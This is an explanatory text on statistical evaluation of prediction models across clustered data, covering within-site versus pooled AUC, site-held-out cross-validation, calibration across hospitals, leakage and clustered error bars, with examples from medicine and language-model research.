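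In the most extreme data, each source contains only positives or only negatives. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) describes collections assembled from studies that each covered one condition or a few related ones. If every image of a condition comes from the same laboratory, a model that recognises the laboratory can give the same answers as one that recognises the condition. When no source contains both positives and negatives, λ is zero and the within-site AUC is undefined. Adding more cases from single-class sources would not help, because the evaluator needs sources that contain both classes.

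### Hard questions in language-model research

Language-model researchers have run into the same problem, with questions instead of hospitals. Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning, or trace, before they answer. Researchers have tried to predict from the early part of a trace whether the answer will be right, often using a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Published probes have AUCs of 0.79 to 0.95, some after only a few words.

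Bulut (2026) argues in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that such figures may mostly measure how hard the question is. Models usually get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so a probe that detects difficulty will do well across questions even if it cannot tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same question. Most studies record one attempt per question, so λ is zero and the AUC includes no comparisons between attempts at the same question.

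Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt succeeds, using 192,315 attempts by the model DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 mathematics problems. The predictor for each attempt was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. It used neither the trace nor the text of the question, and its AUC was 0.873, well inside the published range.

Bulut then rebuilt one of the published probes on a public dataset with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. The probe used the model's internal activity over the first four tokens (words or pieces of words) and had a pooled AUC of 0.849. When Bulut compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the AUC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). The two figures come from different subsets of the attempts, but those 22 problems contain 94% of the failures. The probe seems to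 have been detecting how hard each problem was.

Traces still carry some information about individual attempts. A probe that Bulut trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, and in three of the 22 problems failures were recognisable from the start. Bulut also warns that the "other attempts" predictor misranks attempts at the same problem. If six of ten attempts succeed, each successful attempt has five successes among the other nine, while each failure has six. The predictor therefore ranks every failure above every success, and its within-problem AUC is exactly 0 when the fair reference value is 0.5.

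*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In one example, an agent tried two programming tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives each run its task's failure rate has a pooled AUC of 0.90 and a within-task AUC of 0.50. In the paper's largest collection, 80,036 runs, a predictor based only on how often the same model had failed at the same task had a pooled AUC of 0.945. A predictor that used the first five steps of the run had a pooled AUC of 0.69 and a within-task AUC of 0.54. Fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC compared two runs of the same model at the same task.

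### Limiting the comparison to patients at one site

The direct remedy is to drop the cross-site pairs. An evaluator calculates an AUC at each site and then averages them. Sites where every patient is ill, or none is, drop out because they contain no pairs. There are several ways to weight the rest, and the mammography model shows how much the choice matters:

| Average | Weight on each site | Original mammography model |
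|---|---|---|
| Within-cluster concordance | Its number of pairs, dᵢhᵢ | 0.86 |
| Centre-adjusted AUC | Its share of the ill patients, dᵢ / D | 0.88 |
| Macro-average | Equal | 0.87 |

All three are well below 0.945. Within-cluster concordance is the simplest to interpret, as it is how often the model correctly ranks two patients from the same site. Meisner and colleagues explain that the centre-adjusted AUC describes a model's performance when each centre sets its own threshold so that the false-alarm rate is the same everywhere. In a later paper, *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019), the same three researchers propose also using the centre-adjusted AUC as the training target.

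The weights matter more when sites differ a lot. The CRASH trial, which tested a steroid in people with head injuries, included 2,081 patients with moderate or severe injuries at 35 European centres. A model used age, movement and pupil reaction to predict death within six months. The AUC here is a c-index for survival times, which also counts pairs in which both patients died at different times. It was 0.80 over all patients, and between 0.70 and 0.81 at the middle half of the centres.

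The average within-centre AUC was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 when each centre was weighted by the inverse of its sampling variance. One centre had 494 of the patients and another had 107 of the 553 deaths, so both strongly influenced any average weighted by size. A centre with few patients but an estimate that looked unusually precise also contributed to the 0.84. When centres differ this much, it is safer to use a random-effects average, which allows the true value to vary between centres and gave 0.77 here.

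An evaluator can match pairs on more than one attribute, for instance by pairing only exams of the same type from the same site. Each extra condition removes another shortcut but leaves fewer pairs, so the estimate becomes noisier.

Another option is to add measures that do not compare patients with each other. Sudjianto and Liu point to the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The pooled Brier score is the average of the site scores weighted by site size, so it cannot be better than the score at the best site. As with accuracy, the pooled score can still be good when one site's score is bad, if a large site has a good score.

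### When comparisons between sites matter

Cross-site pairs are useful when a model ranks patients from different sites together. Suppose a central service reads scans from twelve hospitals and uses a model to put the most urgent first. Patients from all twelve hospitals are then in one queue, and the pooled AUC measures how well the model orders it.

In *Does ignoring clustering in multicenter data influence the performance of prediction models?*, Wynants, Vergouwe and colleagues base the choice between centre-level and population-level performance on how the model will be used. They recommend the centre level when a hospital is deciding how to treat its own patients, such as those with an ovarian tumour. The population level can be right for a national guideline, or for a chlamydia screening programme that selects people from many neighbourhoods.

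In their own data on ovarian tumours, from 2,224 women at 15 centres, one set of predictions included an adjustment for how common cancer was at each centre after accounting for the women's own characteristics. The adjustment was the same for every woman at a centre, so it could not change their order, and the within-centre AUC was 0.88 with or without it. The pooled AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.91 with the adjustment. This gain helps someone who ranks women from all 15 centres together, but not a doctor who ranks women at a single centre.

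A similar choice arises with agents. Knowing which tasks are hard helps an operator allocate computing time, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that allocating it by task difficulty solved more tasks on a fixed budget than stopping unpromising runs did. For deciding whether to stop a run that is under way, the relevant measure is the within-task AUC. In their simulations, stopping runs early helped only once the within-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

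Even for a shared queue, a pooled AUC is only valid if the test set has the same mix of sites and disease rates as the queue. The mammography figure of 0.945 fails this condition because 31% of the British patients in the test set had cancer, compared with 1% of the American patients, and no screening service sees that mix. A high pooled AUC can also hide an unfair queue. The score that depended only on the hospital would place all 1,000 patients from A ahead of everyone from B, so B's 50 ill patients would wait behind 500 healthy people from A.

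### Calibration and thresholds across sites

Pooling can also hide poor calibration, because overestimates at one site and underestimates at another can cancel, just as they can between groups. If a model gives every patient at hospitals A and B a risk of 27.5%, a pooled calibration plot will show perfect agreement (550 cases in 2,000), even though the true rate is 50% at A and 5% at B. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 10%, all of B's patients will get a treatment that 95% of them do not need.

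Errors in how widely predictions are spread can also cancel when sites are pooled. The calibration slope measures these errors. It is 1 for an ideal model, below 1 if predictions are too extreme and above 1 if they are not extreme enough. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* tested a model on 328 dialysis patients at four centres, each time using a version trained on the other three. The pooled slope was 0.36, which suggests predictions that are much too extreme, but the slopes at the four centres were 0.06, 0.23, 1.28 and 1.99. These estimates are noisy, with only 70 to 100 patients per centre. Still, the usual response to a slope of 0.36 is to pull every prediction towards the average, which could well make calibration worse at the two centres with slopes above 1.

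Even a well-fitted model can perform somewhat differently across the population and within individual centres. Wynants and colleagues show that ordinary logistic regression, fitted to pooled data, gives risks that are right for the population but too close to the average within each centre. At a typical centre, more than 80% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% will have the disease, and fewer than 20% of those with a predicted risk of 20%. By their formula, the within-centre calibration slope is about 1.13 when differences between centres account for 20% of the variation in outcomes, and about 1.03 when they account for 5%, so the problem is small in many datasets. In their simulations, predictions adjusted for each centre were well calibrated both across the population and within centres, but a new centre has no adjustment until it has collected some outcomes.

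A good AUC at every site does not show that one threshold will work at all of them, because a site's AUC stays the same when all its scores shift by the same amount. In the earlier example, the AUC is 0.80 at both hospitals and scores are one point higher at A. A threshold that gives false alarms for 10% of healthy patients at B gives them for 39% at A, and it catches 82% of ill patients at A but only 46% at B. Tsue and colleagues warn that such a shift can call for different thresholds even when the separate AUCs agree. An evaluator who expects all sites to share one threshold should therefore report each site's sensitivity, specificity and calibration at that threshold, along with its AUC.

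## Testing on sites the model has never seen

A within-site AUC can still overestimate how well a model will do at a new hospital. If the model trained on patients from the test hospital, it may have learned that hospital's equipment, coding habits and mix of patients, which will differ elsewhere. To estimate how a model will do at a new hospital, an evaluator has to keep every patient from at least one hospital out of training.

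### New patients and new sites

Cross-validation lets evaluators test on all their data without scoring a model on cases it learned from. They divide the data into parts, called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. In random cross-validation, they assign patients to folds at random, so a large hospital has patients in both the training and test data every time. In site-held-out cross-validation, each fold contains all the data from one site. Machine-learning researchers usually call this leave-one-site-out, and medical statisticians call it internal-external cross-validation.

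Testing on held-out sites estimates how a model will do at a hospital that has supplied no data, while random folds estimate how it will do for the next patient at a hospital already in the data. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a general rule, which is to decide what will be new when someone uses the model and then hold out units of that kind. The rule also applies to units smaller than a site, such as people. A dataset of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people has 30 independent units for any claim about new people, so all of a person's segments belong on the same side of the split.

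An evaluator who redraws random folds a hundred times will get a very steady average, but it will still measure performance only on patients from known sites, so repetition can't replace splitting the data by site.

### How to hold out sites

The evaluator first has to decide what counts as one site. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared random and source-held-out folds on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some of the public collections they used had a common origin, so they merged these before splitting. Otherwise a model could have trained on one collection and been "new" to its near twin. The procedure is then:

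1. Set aside all the data from one site.
2. Using only the other sites, carry out every step that learns from data. This includes filling in missing values, scaling, selecting features and harmonisation (adjusting measurements so that sites look alike).
3. Choose the model's settings in an inner loop, which leaves out each of the remaining sites in turn. Repeat step 2 inside this loop, and keep the settings with the best average score.
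4. Train with those settings on all the remaining sites, and score the result once on the site from step 1.
5. Repeat for every site, and record one score for each.
6. Apply steps 2 and 3 to all the sites together, and train the final model on everything.

If the inner loop used random folds, it would favour settings that fit the quirks of the training sites. The nested version takes more computing time. By Baygin and colleagues' formula, seven sites and 20 candidate settings need 7 × (6 × 20 + 1) = 847 training runs before the final model is trained.

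The recorded scores describe how well the whole procedure works. They come from models that each trained on one site fewer than the final model, so they tend to slightly underestimate its performance.

A simpler design is to develop a model at some hospitals and test it once at another. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against doing this in the study that develops the model. Holding out a hospital leaves less data for the final model, and testing at only one hospital cannot show how much performance varies between hospitals. The score also depends on how easy that hospital's cases are. When Leinonen and colleagues trained models on a single source, some scored higher on a new source than in cross-validation at the training source.

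Collins and colleagues prefer to use all the data for development and hold out each site in turn. They accept a single held-out hospital or country as a compromise when the dataset is very large and refitting is slow. External validation comes later, in new data from the population where the model will be used. They also suggest investigating sites where the model does badly, which could lead developers to drop a site and refit. Developers who drop a site should still report its score, because the average over the remaining sites will be higher than a new hospital should expect.

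### Keeping the held-out site out of every step

Baygin and colleagues warn against selecting features or normalising measurements on the full dataset before splitting it. Harmonising measurements across sites carries the same risk. ComBat, a popular method, estimates how far each site's measurements are shifted and stretched, then removes the difference. If the evaluator runs it on all sites at once, data from the held-out site influence the correction, so the site is no longer fully unseen. A new hospital would also have no such correction until it had collected some data.

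Some adjustments are safe because they use only the patient's own data. In *Are Complex Models Always Better?*, Thrainnsson, Zhang and Khatami scaled each channel of a patient's sleep recording by that patient's average and spread. A clinic could do this for its first patient.

Labels can also leak information from the training sites into the test site. The ECG labels from Shandong Provincial Hospital did not indicate whether an abnormal recording had a normal underlying rhythm, so Leinonen and colleagues filled in that label using a model they had trained on the other four sources. When Shandong was the held-out source, some of its test labels were therefore derived from the training data. This affects one label out of 17, so it probably changes the overall results very little.

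The point at which training stops is also a setting that has to be chosen. Rao, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion*, trained a neural network to recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from brain scans. For each random fold, they trained for up to 100 passes through the training data and kept the version that was most accurate on the same fold they used to report results. In one run, accuracy dropped from 74.9% to 69.7% between two consecutive passes while the AUC barely changed. When accuracy varies this much, picking the best pass can add several points by luck, so the pass should be chosen in the inner loop, which leaves out the reported fold.

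### One score for each site

Some sites have only one outcome class. The ADHD scans that Rao and colleagues used came from seven sites, two of which had scanned only people without ADHD. At those two sites, accuracy is the same as specificity, and the AUC is undefined. Rao and colleagues mark these two sites in their table and give averages with and without them.

Rare outcomes cause the same problem in larger datasets. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,395 patients at seven hospitals. Only six of the patients had the fungus *Cryptococcus*, so at least one hospital had no case. An average over diagnoses may therefore include different diagnoses at different sites, and the evaluator should list the diagnoses in each average.

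It is tempting to get round small or one-sided sites by joining the predictions from all the folds and computing one AUC. This brings back the pairs of patients from different sites, and now a different model has scored each patient in such a pair. Suppose three hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and a model has learned nothing except the average disease rate in its training data:

| Held-out hospital | Disease rate there | Risk given to every patient there | AUC there |
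|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | 0.50 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| C | 30% | 15% | 0.50 |

When the hospital with the highest disease rate is held out, the remaining training data has the lowest rate, so an uninformative model gives that hospital's patients the lowest predicted risks. The AUC over the pooled predictions is 0.36, which makes the model appear worse than guessing. A useful model would lose some of its apparent accuracy for the same reason.

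*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes this bias when evaluators hold out one patient at a time. Removing an ill patient slightly lowers the disease rate among the rest, and removing a healthy one raises it. Models tend to predict close to the average of their training data, so ill patients get slightly lower scores than healthy ones. On purely random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. A useless rule that predicts the negative of the training average gets a perfect AUC of 1.

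Their remedy is to remove one random training case of the opposite class each time, to keep the disease rate in the training data constant. Across 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. They also found that the bias distorts the choice of settings by favouring models that stray further from the average.

Austin and colleagues did not study whole sites, where the disease rate can shift much more and rebalancing would discard more data. Computing the AUC within each site and then averaging avoids the problem, because the same model has scored both patients in every pair. Poor calibration caused by a different disease rate is still a real error, however, and the evaluator should report it.

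For predictions of a quantity, evaluators often use R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. It is 0 if the predictions do no better than giving everyone the average, and negative if they do worse. Pooling predictions from different sites makes R² hard to interpret because the variation then includes differences between sites. Calculating R² separately for each site can also be misleading. If a measurement has a standard deviation of 1 at a new site and the model predicts exactly 2 too high for everybody, R² is 1 − 4/1 = −3, even though the model gets every difference between people right.

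*The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (Soliman, 2026) uses IQ to predict how much people move their heads in a scanner, with data from 935 people at 19 sites. R² was −0.074 for the predictions from all sites combined. It was negative at every held-out site, falling to −3.78 at a site with five people. Soliman notes that sites differ in how much people typically move, so these values do not prove that IQ and movement are unrelated within a site.

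### How close the estimates come

Checking whether either kind of cross-validation is accurate requires comparing its estimate with performance at a site not used in the cross-validation. Leinonen and colleagues did this with 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set one source aside and estimated performance on the other four twice, once with random folds and once with folds that each held out a whole source. Then they trained on all four and measured the AUC on the fifth. They repeated this for each source with four kinds of model, averaging the AUC over the diagnoses.

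| Model | Average error, random folds | Average error, sources held out | Typical error, random folds | Typical error, sources held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer neural network | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Boosted decision trees | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

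A positive error means the estimate was too optimistic. Random folds gave overly optimistic estimates for all four models, and holding out sources removed nearly all of that bias. The last two columns show the root mean square error, which combines the bias with the scatter from source to source. Holding out sources reduced this error less, and hardly at all for the transformer, so an estimate with no bias on average can still be far off for the next hospital.

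Five sources are also too few to measure bias precisely. The residual network's errors with held-out sources had a standard deviation of 0.137, so their average has a standard error of about 0.06, and the true bias could easily be several hundredths in either direction. The evidence that random folds overestimate performance is stronger, because they did so for all four models. In Leinonen and colleagues' experiments with one training source at a time, random folds also overestimated the average AUC at the other sources in 19 of 20 combinations of model and source.

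With two or three sites, the estimate also becomes more pessimistic, because leaving out one site of three removes a third of the data from training on average, along with much of its variety. Baygin and colleagues describe the uncertainty with few sites as very high.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that the variance of a cross-validated score has two parts. Sampling variance depends on which cases happen to be in the dataset, and split noise comes from randomly assigning those cases to folds. For a given training size, the ordinary cross-validation schemes differ only in split noise. Using more computing to repeat the random splits reduces this noise but not the sampling variance. With ordinary random folds, the AUC compares only patients in the same fold, which adds split noise that grows with the number of folds.

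Their proofs assume independent cases, so they don't directly cover patients clustered in hospitals, but the distinction still helps. There is only one way to hold out each of five hospitals once, so the folds add no split noise. The remaining uncertainty comes from which five hospitals are in the dataset, and only more hospitals can reduce it. The held-out scores can give a prediction interval for the next hospital, but with only five hospitals it will be very wide.

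### Where the score fell

Several studies have scored the same kind of model with random splits and with held-out sites:

| Task | Sites | Measure | Random split | Sites held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later cognitive impairment, from sleep recordings | 3 | AUC | 0.854 | 0.510 |
| Respiratory pathogens, from basic patient data | 7 | AUC, averaged over pathogens | 0.770 | 0.684 |
| Invasive cordgrass, from aerial images | 5 | F1 | 86.8% | 77.8% |
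| Depression, from brain scans | 10 | Accuracy | 67.8% | 66.2% |
| ADHD, from brain scans | 7 | Accuracy | 74.8% | 76.5% (five sites) |

F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity in a single figure (their harmonic mean). It is high only when both are.

Performance fell most in the sleep study. Thrainnsson and colleagues tried to predict from the overnight recordings of 622 patients who would have cognitive impairment three to seven years later. The model that did best with random folds, a set of boosted decision trees, was hardly better than guessing at a site it had not seen. Other tree-based models had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.99 on their training data but 0.51 to 0.63 across sites.

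Hu and colleagues used models to predict which of 21 pathogens a patient in Sichuan was carrying, from 15 facts available before any laboratory result, such as age, date and type of specimen. Average F1 fell from 0.155 when patients were split at random to 0.107 when each hospital in turn was left out of training and used for testing, though the 95% interval around the random-split figure (0.104 to 0.209) includes the lower value. Lack of training data does not explain the fall, because the models trained on about 86% of the patients on average when a hospital was left out, compared with 80% in the random split. A model may have learned which specimens each hospital tends to take, or which pathogens were circulating in its area. Hu and colleagues do not consider the models fit for clinical use, even at the seven hospitals in the study.

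The same problem arises with places. Le Guillou, Brehier and colleagues (2026), in *Training strategy over architecture*, mapped *Spartina*, an invasive cordgrass, around the Bay of Brest. They cut aerial images into 810 squares about 45 metres across and assigned the squares to five folds. On average, 34% of the test squares had training squares on every side, and mapping a square is easier when the model was trained on the surrounding marsh than when the square is in a new estuary.

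Part of the fall in the cordgrass study may be due to the smaller training set. Holding out the estuary of Le Faou removed 283 of the 810 squares (35%) from training, while a random fold removes 20%. Le Guillou and colleagues also tested the model at a separate site not used in training, where its estimate agreed with a manual map to within 2.4%. This is encouraging, but if the comparison is of total areas, the totals can agree even when the model puts the grass in the wrong places, because missed patches and false ones can cancel out.

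### Where the score held up

In *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning*, Long, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of 1,160 people from ten sites in China, about half of whom had depression. Their network diagnoses depression from how strongly activity in different brain regions is linked. Testing it on held-out sites instead of a random split lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points. The random-split accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.2 points over five runs with different random seeds, so the 1.6-point drop is well within the variation between runs.

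Long and colleagues weight each site in the held-out figure by its number of patients because they consider small sites less representative. A hospital wondering what performance to expect would also want an average that weights all sites equally.

In the ADHD study of 768 participants, accuracy stayed about the same when sites were held out. It was 74.8% for all participants without holding out sites, and the held-out average over all seven sites was 74.9% with equal weights and 75.8% when larger sites counted for more. The higher held-out figure of 76.5% is not directly comparable with the 74.8% because it averages only the five sites that had both people with ADHD and people without.

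### Why the results differ

Random folds inflate a model's score only if the model can identify the site and the site helps predict the label. Identifying the site is usually easy. Leinonen and colleagues trained a network to tell which of five sources an ECG came from, and it was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always naming the largest source. Using only the list of diagnoses, without the ECG, gave 62.5% accuracy. Whether identifying the site helps predict the label depends mostly on how much disease rates and labelling habits differ between sites. An evaluator can tabulate the disease rates before training a model.

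The type of model and its inputs matter too. The ADHD study's team had earlier built another network for the same disorder, also using the public ADHD-200 scans. The earlier network worked on the raw sequence of brain images, whereas the newer one uses four summary maps per person. The earlier network's accuracy was 98.7% with random folds and 78.4% with held-out sites. Summary maps may remove much of what identifies a scanner, but the two networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

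Another possible reason is that the depression and ADHD models had less performance to lose. Labelling every ADHD study participant healthy would be 63.5% accurate, so a random-split accuracy of 74.8% leaves little room for a large contribution from site signals. The sleep model's AUC of 0.854 left much more room. The number of sites may also matter, since a model trained on nine hospitals benefits less from learning patterns specific to any one of them than a model trained on two. But these few studies differ in almost everything, and none of them varied one factor at a time across datasets.

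Rao and colleagues treat their result as reasonable evidence, but not a guarantee, that the network does not rely mainly on site signals. This seems right. Their earlier network shows how large a fall can be on much the same data. But a model whose score holds up may still contain some site signals. With only five or ten sites, noise could easily mask a moderate loss. Larger training sets could also offset the loss, since holding out one of seven sites leaves more training data on average than holding out one of five folds.

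Using site signals may also change a model's calibration at a new hospital without changing its accuracy much. Some shortcuts exist at every site. In one comparison by Rao and colleagues across the seven sites, 79% of the people with ADHD were male, compared with 47% of the others, and those with ADHD were more than a year younger on average. A network that had learned to recognise boys' brains would keep part of its accuracy at any new site with the same imbalance.

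A more direct check is to train a classifier to recognise the site from the model's inputs or its internal activity, as Leinonen and colleagues did with inputs. If the classifier succeeds, the site information is available to the model, though the model may not use it. The two ADHD sites without patients allow a sharper test, because a network that recognised those sites could call all 148 people there healthy and always be right. When the sites were held out, the network was right for about 71% of these people, a figure calculated from the published averages. If it did much better on the same people with random folds, it had probably learned to recognise the sites.

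### Spread, rankings and features

Random folds each contain roughly the same mix of sites, so they hide how much performance varies between sites. In the cordgrass study, the standard deviation across folds rose from 1.3 points with random folds to 6.9 points with held-out sites. In the ADHD study, it rose from 0.5 to 2.4 points over the five mixed sites. Some of the increase is noise in the scores of small sites.

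The best model can also change when the test sites are unseen. With random folds, Thrainnsson and colleagues would have chosen boosted trees with all 83 features. On unseen sites, the best result they report came from logistic regression with 74 features and a penalty that removes weak predictors, which had an AUC of 0.634. In the ECG study, by contrast, the two neural networks beat the two simpler methods, and their lead was clearest with held-out sources. The ECG study had more than 100,000 recordings, while Thrainnsson and colleagues had 622 patients, so complex models may need a lot of varied data before they do better at new sites.

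Le Guillou and colleagues used random folds to compare 12 training strategies for three kinds of network. They argue that the ranking is still reliable because the test squares were about equally close to training squares in every comparison. But strategies can differ in how much they gain from that closeness, as the sleep models did. The largest differences, about 10 points, may well hold on new estuaries, but the kinds of network differed by less than a point, so their order could easily change.

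The nine features that Thrainnsson and colleagues dropped described sex, race and body mass index. These may carry real information about the risk of cognitive impairment, but they also differ between the populations that clinics serve. The researchers also replaced missing body mass index values with the average, so if some clinics seldom record body mass index, the repeated value would help to identify them.

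Once held-out scores have been used to choose models and features, they are no longer a fair estimate of performance on new data. When the Swiss team submitted a model to the competition that had supplied the data, its AUC on hidden cases was 0.553, down from 0.634. Some of the drop may reflect differences between patients, and some is expected after picking the best of many combinations on three sites. The inner loop is meant to prevent this selection effect by keeping the choice of model separate from the score that the evaluator reports.

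### Facial movements across five datasets

Research on facial expressions shows that held-out data can affect one measure much more than another. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied models that detect action units, small facial movements such as raising the upper lip. Researchers usually test these models on random folds of a single dataset, with no person in both the training and test data, and often report F1 gains of 0.01 or 0.02.

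Hinduja and colleagues repeated such a test on one popular dataset, BP4D+, with four different random assignments of people to three folds. They used the variation between folds to derive a 95% margin of ±0.065 in F1, averaged over 12 action units. The F1 scores of the 17 published methods they list for this dataset range only from 0.627 to 0.668. They conclude that how these methods rank could depend on which people were in which fold.

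The margin probably overstates the noise in published averages, because it describes one action unit in one fold. A published figure averages over 12 action units and all the folds, which cancels some of the noise. Still, the smallest gains look doubtful without repeated splits.

They then held out each of five datasets in turn, training a model on the other four and testing it on the one held out. For raising the upper lip, F1 was on average 0.47 lower on the held-out dataset than on the datasets the model had trained on, and AUC was 0.07 lower. For tightening the eyelids, F1 was 0.39 lower and AUC was 0.03 lower. The model still ranked images fairly well, but its fixed threshold of 0.5 worked badly on new data.

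Even a model with constant error rates would have lost F1 here, because the datasets differ greatly in how often each movement occurs. The raised upper lip appears in 65% of the labelled images in BP4D+ but in only 1.1% of those in UNBC, a collection of faces in pain. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on both datasets would have an F1 of 0.84 on BP4D+ and 0.08 on UNBC, where almost all its alarms would be false. The measured F1 scores were 0.885 and 0.036. An evaluator who looks only at F1 could mistake a change in base rate for a failure to recognise faces, so reports should also include the AUC, and the sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold.

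Hinduja and colleagues point out that holding out whole datasets keeps results from depending on the luck of a random split. The choice of datasets still affects the results. Overlapping teams created BP4D and BP4D+, so holding out one leaves a closely related dataset in training. The model did much better on these two than on UNBC.

### When the model stays at its training sites

Testing on held-out hospitals gives the wrong estimate if the model will be used only at the hospitals whose data trained it. Leinonen and colleagues recommend random folds when several hospitals build a model together for their own use. The model can then legitimately use information about each hospital's equipment and habits, so holding a hospital out would understate how well the model will work for its patients. All of a patient's records still need to stay in the same fold, and the evaluator should still report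 each hospital's score. If practice is changing, it also makes sense to test on the most recent patients, because random folds mix earlier and later patients.

Held-out sites can also be too similar to each other. More than 70% of the ECGs came from China, and all seven hospitals in the pathogen study are in one province. Scores from such data estimate how a model will perform at another hospital of the same kind, but for a hospital in a different country or health system, they are closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

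Many hospitals fall between these cases, because they will collect some data of their own before relying on a new model. An evaluator can imitate this by adjusting the model's calibration or threshold on the first few hundred patients from the held-out site and scoring it on the rest. If the evaluator reports the score on those later patients with and without the adjustment, a hospital can judge whether collecting its own data first is worth the delay.

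## Putting error bars on the score of each group

An accuracy of 90% measured on 3,000 independent cases is precise to about one percentage point. Suppose an evaluator splits those cases into groups of 30, and the model gets 27 right in one of them. That group also scores 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

| Cases | Correct | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
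| 3,000 | 2,700 | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 270 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 27 | 0.74 to 0.97 | 0.22 |

95% intervals should contain the true score in 95% of repeated samples. The share that actually contain it is called coverage, and a method with low coverage gives intervals that are too narrow. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a group with a tenth of the cases has an interval about three times as wide.

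### Intervals for small groups

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. The more familiar textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly here. For 27 correct out of 30 it runs from 0.79 to 1.01, which is impossible, and for 30 out of 30 it shrinks to a single point at 1. The Wilson interval consists of every true accuracy that would make the observed result unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its ends are:

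(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 out of 30, the interval runs from 0.89 to 1. The same formula works for sensitivity if n is the number of ill people in the group, and for specificity if n is the number of healthy people.

The smaller of the two outcome classes sets the precision of the AUC. With d ill and h healthy patients, the sampling variance is roughly a/d + b/h, where a and b depend on the model's scores. However large h becomes, the variance cannot fall below a/d. For a group with 25 ill and 475 healthy patients and an AUC of 0.80, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of ±0.106. Ten times as many healthy patients would reduce the margin only to ±0.105, while ten times as many ill patients would reduce it to ±0.036.

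### Patients from the same site

All these intervals assume independent cases, and clustering makes them too narrow. For sites of equal size, the sampling variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per site, and ρ is the share of the variation in case scores that comes from differences between sites. Even a small ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Ten sites with 500 patients each and ρ = 0.02 have a design effect of 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98, so the 5,000 patients give about as much information as 455 independent ones. If the model is 90% accurate overall, ρ = 0.02 means the sites' true accuracies have a standard deviation of only about four percentage points.

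Adding patients from the same ten sites hardly helps. Doubling the number at each site raises the equivalent number of independent patients from 455 to 477, and it can never exceed 10 / 0.02 = 500. Spreading the original 5,000 patients over 100 sites would raise it to about 2,500.

For a single group, m is the number of that group's members at each site, so clustering often widens the error bars less for small groups. A group with ten patients at each of ten sites has a design effect of 1.18. But if all 100 patients come from one hospital, the evaluator can't tell how much of the score is due to the group and how much to the hospital.

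Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because the benchmark could have included other questions. Similarly, an evaluator who only wants to know how the model does at these ten hospitals can treat them as fixed, but one who makes a claim about hospitals in general has to allow for the choice of hospitals.

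### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

Sites are rarely equal in size, and nobody knows ρ beforehand. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a method from the social sciences to language-model evaluation that avoids both problems. The clustered standard error takes three steps:

1. Subtract the mean score from each case's score.
2. Add up these differences within each site.
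3. Square the site totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of cases.

The formula is SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²), where s_ic is the score of case i at site c and s̄ is the mean. If cases at a site are unrelated, positive and negative differences from the mean mostly cancel in step 2. If the model does badly at a whole site, the differences add up to a large total.

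In language-model tests, a cluster is often a set of questions about the same passage of text. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one, so each question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent question would. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

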